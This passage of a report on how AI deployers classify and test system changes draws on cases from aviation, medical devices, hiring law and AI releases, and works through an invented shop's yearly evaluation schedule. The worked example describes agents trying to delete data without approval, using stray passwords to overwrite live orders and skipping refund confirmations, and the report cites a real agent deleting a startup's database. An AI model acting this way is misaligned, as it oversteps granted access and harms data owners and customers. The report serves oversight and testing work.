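Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a company describing a change as smaller than it was. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push its nose down automatically. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) quotes minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting where staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function. A Boeing employee authorised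 to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed.

Boeing first designed MCAS to act in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, and later extended it to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. According to the agreed facts, one of them discovered the wider role of MCAS in a simulator in November 2016, but neither pilot told the group, which removed all mention of MCAS from its report. The manuals of US airlines left it out too. Two crashes in which MCAS repeatedly forced the plane's nose down killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

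Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. How much any one person intended is less clear. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed. A company can give its regulator a false description even when each person involved knows only part of the facts. An AI company has the same problem if the engineer who widens a permission and the person who classifies the change work from different documents.

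### A redesigned medical device

Olympus makes duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass through a patient's mouth to reach the small intestine. Around 2010, it began selling a redesigned model, the TJF-Q180V, in the United States, with a sealed channel at the tip meant to keep fluids out. Olympus had concluded that the redesign didn't need a new submission to the FDA, but the agency later disagreed and asked for one. Olympus applied in 2014, and the FDA cleared a modified version in January 2016, after hospitals had been using the device for about five years.

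A report by Democratic staff of the US Senate's health committee (2016) linked sealed-channel duodenoscopes from Olympus and two other makers to at least 25 outbreaks that infected at least 250 patients worldwide between 2012 and 2015. An earlier submission might not have prevented the outbreaks, since the FDA could have cleared the design without noticing the cleaning problem. But it would have given someone outside the company a reason to ask how well hospitals could disinfect the new tip.

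In December 2018 Olympus's medical subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing the devices without filing required reports about infections in 2012 and 2013, and agreed to pay $85 million. When a company skips the review of a change, it loses one chance to find a fault, and incident reports give the regulator the next. Withholding those reports removes that chance too.

### Heart devices and long chains of approvals

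Small changes can accumulate even when a regulator approves every one. Rome and colleagues (2014) studied US approvals of pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar heart devices from 1979 to 2012. They found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, which are applications to change an approved device. The median original approval had 50 supplements. Some supplements concerned only manufacturing, but others introduced new models that doctors later implanted. Of 64 supplements that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012 in a category for significant changes, only 15 included new data from human patients.

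This was lawful, and no manufacturer had to hide anything. It also benefits patients, who get improved batteries and leads without waiting years for a new trial. But a device with 50 supplements may have little in common with the one doctors tested in patients, and a reviewer who looks at the latest supplement may never reconsider the whole device. An AI system that changes 40 times a year would take 15 months to go through as many changes as the median heart device.

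### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions in hiring and promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides human conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters give the score no more weight than other factors.

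In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use the tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues' main complaint is that outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law, because employers who decide the law doesn't cover them don't have to publish or explain that decision.

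The city's enforcement relied mostly on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they never hear about. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

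### Unreported injuries

People who have reasons not to report workplace injuries sometimes try to keep them off the record. The US Government Accountability Office (2009) surveyed doctors and nurses who treat injured workers. More than half said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries. Over a third said companies or workers had asked for treatment that would keep an injury off the record but was not enough to treat it properly. These requests were possible because whether an injury is recorded depends on the type of treatment. The survey does not show how many injuries went unrecorded.

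Since 2015, US employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours when a worker loses a limb or an eye or is hospitalized because of a work injury. OSHA received 10,388 reports in the first year and estimated that perhaps half or more of such injuries still went unreported. Since these injuries are hard to overlook, an AI company should expect to miss a larger share of subtle failures.

Inspectors who use injury reports to choose which workplaces to visit add to underreporting, because employers who report honestly are more likely to be inspected. A rule that every serious AI incident leads to a full evaluation similarly penalizes product teams that report honestly. The rule is still right for the high tier, but the company should pay for those evaluations from a central budget so that teams don't lose money by reporting.

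### Three disputes over AI releases

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a safety report. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a company spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate report. The model beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, and OpenAI later offered it to paying ChatGPT users.

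OpenAI's reply is a reasonable argument against a full report on catastrophic risks, since a model no more capable than its predecessors probably adds little to those risks. It is a weak argument for publishing nothing, because a model can become easier to misuse without being a frontier model. CyberScoop reported a test by SplxAI, a security company, in which GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells such tests, so its result needs confirmation. No law then required a report, and the lack of one doesn't show that OpenAI skipped safety testing.

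Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises Google made to the US government and at international summits. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was experimental, that the company had already run safety tests, and that a model card would follow when the model was ready for full production. By then Google had made the model available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

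Google published a six-page model card about a month after the release. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its safety information "meager", while Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report later, Fortune reported. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments, according to Fortune (2025). In the letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they reject the idea that calling a model "experimental" changes a company's obligations once the public can use it.

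The critics are right that Google shouldn't have called the release experimental when hundreds of millions of people could use it. That label makes sense if a few hundred testers get the model and the company can withdraw it. Google's reply does answer a different accusation, that it released the model untested, and nobody has shown that it did.

The third dispute, in February 2026, was about what a risk rating requires. OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at that level, such as protection against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said this violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

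OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitutes because it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

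The evidence of understatement here is mixed. OpenAI published a full safety report and chose the High rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But it explained its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the release. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own framework should resolve it before it knows which model will benefit. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the company is clarifying the rule or making an excuse for the release.

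### Outside assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor with enough access can challenge a company's own ratings, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold in July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two.

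Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is too commercially sensitive or too useful to malicious people to publish, so the company lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that the company can require some redactions.

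Those redactions can be extensive. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing, which does protect readers, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

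OpenAI signed up four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce, a nonprofit, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company refused.

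Assessors also have limited contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which prevent it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

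OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but says it falls short of the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The larger problem is that the four assessors' announced tasks don't include reviewing OpenAI's materiality decisions, that is, which updates it considered too small to evaluate. The assessors are studying model behaviour, training, monitoring and the quality of tests, and could add this review fairly easily. The public would learn a lot from a statement such as "we re-examined 30 decisions and disagreed with four", which would give away no trade secrets.

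### Which remedies are worth having

The simplest remedy is to presume that every change on a fixed list, such as a new permission or a weaker safeguard, is material. The test then takes place unless the team convinces somebody that the change isn't material. Such a list would have covered the pharmacy assistant's new permissions. It also needs a general clause for anything that alters what the system does, because an unlisted change can have a large effect. To keep teams from avoiding a test by splitting up a change, the company should treat changes that serve one purpose, or that reach the same feature within a month, as a single change. US banking law treats splitting more severely. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime.

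Kwon and Casper describe a trade-off in choosing the triggers. Rules based on what a system does are tied to the real risk but rely on the company's own description. Mechanical rules, such as a limit on total computing power, are easier to verify but will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. A company can use both, since each covers cases the other misses.

Every "not material" decision should have written reasons. Four points are enough for most changes: what the system can do now that it couldn't before, how it compares with the baseline version, what else has changed since the last full evaluation, and what evidence would have led to the opposite decision. Writing this takes perhaps 15 minutes, or ten hours a year for 40 changes. Staff will be tempted to copy the previous record, and only knowing that somebody may read it later will stop them.

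Someone outside the product team should classify each change, for the same reason that the team shouldn't set its own risk tier. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but people elsewhere in the company still share its interest in releasing on time. Boeing's authorised representative formally acted for the regulator and still agreed to the milder description. The bonus of the person classifying changes should therefore not depend on release dates. That person also needs direct access to the change record and the system, because otherwise they depend on what the team tells them.

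A later audit of a random sample is the most valuable addition, because it is the only one of these measures that reveals how often the decisions are wrong. Suppose 36 of the pharmacy chain's 40 changes in a year were marked "not material", four of them wrongly, and an auditor re-examines nine of the 36. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the four is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{32}{9}}{\binom{36}{9}} \approx 70\%.$$

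If the auditor recognises a wrong decision only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to 42%. The auditor therefore needs to test the stored versions from before and after the change, not just read the file. This takes less work than it sounds, because the auditor can concentrate on what the change could have affected. The audit comes too late to prevent the first failure, but its findings can be used to correct the rule before the next one.

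Protecting staff who report problems can reveal information that isn't in a company's records. Staff often know that a "minor" change wasn't minor, as when some of OpenAI's testers sensed that the sycophantic model was slightly off. Kwon and Casper call such protection essential because insiders may be the only reliable source on internal systems. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This protection leaves out many engineers and support staff who would be the first to notice a misdescribed change. A company can extend it to everyone, including contractors, at very little cost.

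Penalties work only if they outweigh the gain from skipping a test. If $G$ is that gain, $s$ the chance of an audit and $d$ the chance that the auditor recognises the violation, the penalty $F$ has to satisfy

$$F > \frac{G}{sd}.$$

With a quarter of decisions audited and half the violations recognised, the penalty must be at least eight times the gain. That is $160,000 for a team that saved $20,000, and $80 million for a leading developer that gained $10 million by releasing a month early. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, and fines of that size can't deter such a developer on their own. Kwon and Casper also suggest fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on outside release until the company complies. The ban would also take away the time the company gained.

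Heavy penalties for a wrong classification could also lead staff not to record a change, which would be worse. A company should therefore punish missing or falsified entries much more severely than mistaken ones, and not punish people who report their own mistakes. A team that repeatedly understates its changes can lose the right to propose classifications, so that every change it makes over the next year gets at least a short test.

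The full set would be excessive for a small deployer. The housing association can manage with a list of material changes, a sentence or two explaining each exception, and a colleague from another department who rereads a few of them every quarter.

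## A year's schedule for three systems

Suppose an online furniture shop runs three AI systems. One summarises documents for staff, one answers customers and issues refunds, and one writes code and can change the live website and its database. The shop and its figures are invented to illustrate the whole procedure.

The summariser is in the low tier because a correction is enough to fix its mistakes. The refund agent is in the medium tier because it acts alone but staff can reverse its actions. The coding agent is in the high tier because it could permanently destroy data. The systems change 20, 60 and 120 times a year respectively, and the shop estimates that 5% of changes cause a serious failure that no trigger catches. The failure rates (λ) are therefore 1, 3 and 6 a year.

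### The intervals

The shop uses the cost formula derived earlier and assumes that a full evaluation has an 80% chance of finding each serious failure ($p = 0.8$), which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{0.75\,\lambda L}}.$$

| System | Cost of a full evaluation ($c$) | λ | Yearly harm per failure ($L$) | Best interval | Interval on a $500,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | $2,000 | 1 | $20,000 | 133 days | 280 days |
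| Refund agent | $10,000 | 3 | $400,000 | 38 days | 81 days |
| Coding agent | $40,000 | 6 | $5 million | 15 days | 32 days |

Most of the $40,000 pays for people's work. *EarlyEval* puts the model fees for one run of a coding benchmark at between several hundred dollars and more than $2,200.

Full evaluations at the best intervals would cost about $1.05 million a year, 90% of it for the coding agent. The shop has $500,000, so it multiplies every interval by 2.1.

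Undetected failures would do another $1.05 million of harm a year at the best intervals, and they do about $2.2 million at the longer ones. The shop therefore saves $550,000 on testing and accepts $1.15 million of extra harm, nearly all of it from the coding agent. At the longer intervals, an extra dollar of testing would avert about $4.40 of harm. Customers will bear part of the extra harm, so a director should sign the decision.

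Engineers also need time to act on the results. The firm that Zhang and Esposito studied had new findings about every two weeks but updated its live agent only three times in five months. This suggests that it found problems faster than it could fix them, though it may simply have preferred large releases.

### Why the formula is rougher for the coding agent

The formula doesn't suit harm that can happen all at once, such as damage to a live database. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The cloud provider let the same command wipe the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

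Suppose a weakness in the shop's agent takes ten days on average to do damage. Even if tests find every weakness, 48% will do damage before the next test on a 15-day schedule, and 70% on a 32-day schedule. With six new weaknesses a year, that means about three accidents a year on the 15-day schedule and about four on the 32-day schedule, so testing twice as often would prevent only about one.

The $5 million is also the least certain figure in the table, because most of a coding agent's failures might waste a few hours' work, while a rare one could close the shop.

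Before the year begins, the shop therefore moves its backups to an account that the agent can't reach and requires a person to approve every deletion. The agent can still overwrite data, so it stays in the high tier. The shop keeps the 32-day interval, at least until it knows whether the new limits work.

### The year

All three systems passed full evaluations on 4 January, funded by the previous year's budget. The earlier decision table determines which test each event needs.

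| Date | Event | Test | Finding | Next full evaluation due | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Refund agent: fine-tune | Short | Garbled refusals; retrained version passes | 26 March, as before | Medium |
| 22 February | Coding agent: new database tool | Full | Tries to delete data without approval; passes on 3 March with a narrower tool | Clock restarts: 4 April | High |
| 18 May | Summariser: supplier changes the model | Short | No difference from the baseline | 11 October, as before | Low |
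| 18 May | Refund agent: same supplier, same change | Short, then full | Believes customers who pose as staff; passes on 28 May after a fix | Clock restarts: 17 August | Medium |
| 12 July | Refund agent: prompt edit that the team calls minor | Short | Skips a safeguard; rewritten edit passes | 17 August, as before | Medium |
| 24 August | Summariser: random check | Full | Staff use it for grievance letters; passes on 6 September | Clock restarts: 24 January | Low to medium |
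| 20 September | Coding agent: overwrites live orders | Full | Uses any password it finds; passes on 1 October after a fix | Clock restarts: 2 November | High |

The shop also ran scheduled evaluations of the refund agent on 26 March, 17 August and 6 November, and of the coding agent about every 32 days.

**The fine-tune.** The team trained the refund agent on 3,000 past decisions, each a plain yes or no. The data were harmless, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety, so the short test covered refusals as well as refunds. The new version refused more abusive requests than the old one, but testers who read the replies found that many made no sense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes how training on yes-or-no answers can make a model worse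 at writing full replies, which distorts its safety scores. The team retrained the agent on complete replies.

Testers also gave each conversation an overall mark out of ten. A person can immediately notice a decline that checklist scores don't show. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the average overall mark for a trial version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 while its checklist scores barely changed.

Engineers wanted to give the coding agent a new tool that could change the structure of the live database. Testers gave the agent harmful requests as well as ordinary work, because something that helps it with ordinary work can also help it carry out harmful requests. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), giving agents harmless task guidance raised both their accuracy on ordinary requests and their rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by an average of 10.3 percentage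 points.

The approval step blocked every deletion in the tests, but the agent tried to delete data without approval in 11 of 400 tasks. The shop counted each attempt as a failure. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring attempts separately from harm done, since a safeguard can hide that an agent keeps trying. The team narrowed the tool so it could add database columns but not remove them, and testers repeated the affected tests.

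The summariser and the refund agent use the same model, rented from a supplier. On 18 May, a daily check like the one Chauvin and colleagues built raised an alarm that the supplier had changed the model. Nobody at the shop knew what had changed, and Reynolds argues that a more opaque change calls for more retesting. So testers ran a short test of every claim for both systems that day, and staff lowered the agent's refund limit to $50.

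Three days later, the supplier confirmed that the model name the shop used now pointed to a newer model. The low-tier summariser needed only the short test. The refund agent needed a full evaluation, which found that the agent too readily accepted customers' claims that they worked for the shop. Engineers moved the check of whether a customer was an employee into ordinary code.

The shop then switched to a dated version of the model but kept its daily check running, because it can't confirm which model the supplier runs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which dated version each general name points to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", pointed to ten successive releases in 19 months. None of the nine companies lets an outsider verify that the model in service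 is the one it evaluated.

Once a year, software randomly picks one of the three systems and a date for an extra check, without warning the teams. This time it picked the summariser. Evaluators read a sample of recent documents and found that the personnel department had begun using it for employees' grievance letters, often without reading the originals, so a bad summary could now lead to somebody losing their job.

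The department wanted to keep using the summariser, so it moved to the medium tier. The shop raised its estimate of $L$ from $20,000 to $160,000, and each evaluation is now more thorough and costs $4,000 instead of $2,000. Together these changes halve the interval to about 140 days.

While clearing out test data, the coding agent found a password in an old settings file, used it and overwrote six hours of live orders. Staff switched off the agent's write access within the hour and restored nearly all the orders from the separate backups. In the full evaluation, testers planted passwords in 150 tasks, and the agent used them in 12. Engineers removed the stray passwords and limited the access each remaining password gave.

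Earlier evaluations had missed this because their test files contained no passwords, so running them every 15 days wouldn't have helped. The stored January version behaved the same way, so no change during the year had introduced the failure. The shop therefore left it out of its estimate of λ, but added planted passwords to every later test.

The coding agent had 11 full evaluations, the refund agent four and the summariser one, at a total cost of $484,000. The systems would have needed the same number without any of these events, because each triggered evaluation restarted the interval between evaluations and so replaced a scheduled one.

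Short tests are much cheaper. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running a fifth of a coding benchmark's tasks, or about 100, cost $41 to $80, against about $225 for all of them. But 100 tasks are enough to detect only a large decline. At $80 each, short tests of all 200 changes would cost $16,000 and use up the rest of the budget. The shop had to repeat failed tests several times, so next year it should set aside some money for repeats.

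### The change that the team called minor

On 12 July, the refund agent's team added "Keep replies under 60 words" to the agent's prompt. The team ran a short test, found no rise in wrong refunds and called the edit minor. The instruction resembled the length limit that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code after four days.

The reviewer, who worked in the finance department, reran the same 300 conversations on the old and new versions and compared what the agent did in each. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, defines a simple measure for this:

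$$D = \Pr\left[g_1(x) \neq g_2(x)\right],$$

where $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ are the kinds of action that the two versions take on request $x$, such as answering, asking for confirmation or paying a refund. Here $D$ was 27 in 300, or 9%. In all 27 cases, the old version had read the amount back to the customer and waited for a yes, while the new one paid at once, apparently to save words.

An update may change actions for the better, so a high $D$ isn't necessarily a failure. The measure also misses mistakes within one kind of action, such as refunding $90 instead of $19. But the reviewer could use it to identify which 27 conversations to read.

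| Entry | Written record |
|---|---|
| Change | 12 July. Adds "Keep replies under 60 words" to the refund agent's prompt. |
| Team's view | Minor. Wording only. No rise in wrong refunds in 300 test conversations. |
| What can it do now that it couldn't before? | Team: nothing. Reviewer: pay a refund without confirming the amount. |
| Comparison with the baseline of 28 May | Baseline confirmed all 300 refunds. New version skipped 27. |
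| Could it fail in a way that earlier tests didn't cover? | Yes. A customer who mistypes an amount no longer gets a chance to correct it. |
| Other changes since the baseline | Two prompt edits in June, neither about refunds. |
| What would have supported the team's view? | No skipped confirmations. |
| Decision | Overturned. This weakens a safeguard, so it needs a full evaluation. The team may rewrite the line instead. |
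| Outcome | 14 July. Line now exempts confirmations. Short test: no skips in 300. Live for 5% of customers on 15 July, for all on 22 July. |

Rewriting the line took two days and avoided a $10,000 evaluation. Even with no skips in 300 tests, the skip rate could still be as high as 1%, which is one reason for the gradual release. Anthropic now uses gradual releases and waiting periods for any change that could make its model less capable.

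American nuclear plants have to keep a similar record. A federal rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires an operator to get the regulator's approval before making any change that meets one of eight conditions. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the possibility of a new type of accident, and a departure from the approved method of evaluation. If none applies, the operator can go ahead but must record why none does. It must send the regulator a summary of these changes at least every 24 months and keep the records of changes to the plant until the plant's licence ends.

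*Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* explains that when a plant's staff decide a change needs no further evaluation, their documentation must match the change's importance for safety. The shop could likewise accept one sentence for a new greeting but require the full record for any change that involves refunds or the live database.

### What an outsider should ask to see

An outsider can judge the schedule from the documents below, without rerunning the tests. The first three help show whether the schedule was sound, and the rest help show whether the shop followed it.

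1. The tier decisions, with the evidence, the approver and any objection that the approver overruled.
2. The interval calculation, with the past results behind λ and $p$, and the director's signature accepting the extra $1.15 million of harm.
3. The rules fixed in advance: the triggers, the pass marks and, as *Evaluation Cards* recommends, who maintains the tests and how users can report a problem.
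4. The change record, with the exact version in service on each date. For software the shop controls, this should include a hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if anybody alters them.
5. Every evaluation report, including failed runs, with the date, version and test conditions. Eleven evaluations of an agent with a λ of 6 should find five or six new failures, so finding none would cast doubt on λ or on the tests.
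6. All the "minor" decisions, including those nobody overturned, and the results of any later audit of them.
7. The log of the random draw, showing that software chose the system and date before anyone told the team.
8. Incident reports, repair dates and complaint counts. Zhang and Esposito used support tickets to check reviewers' scores: tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to technical ones, which supported the improvement in the scores.

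An outsider with only a day could pick five dates at random and ask which version of each system was live on each date and which full evaluation covered it. Staff should be able to answer within minutes from the fourth and fifth documents.
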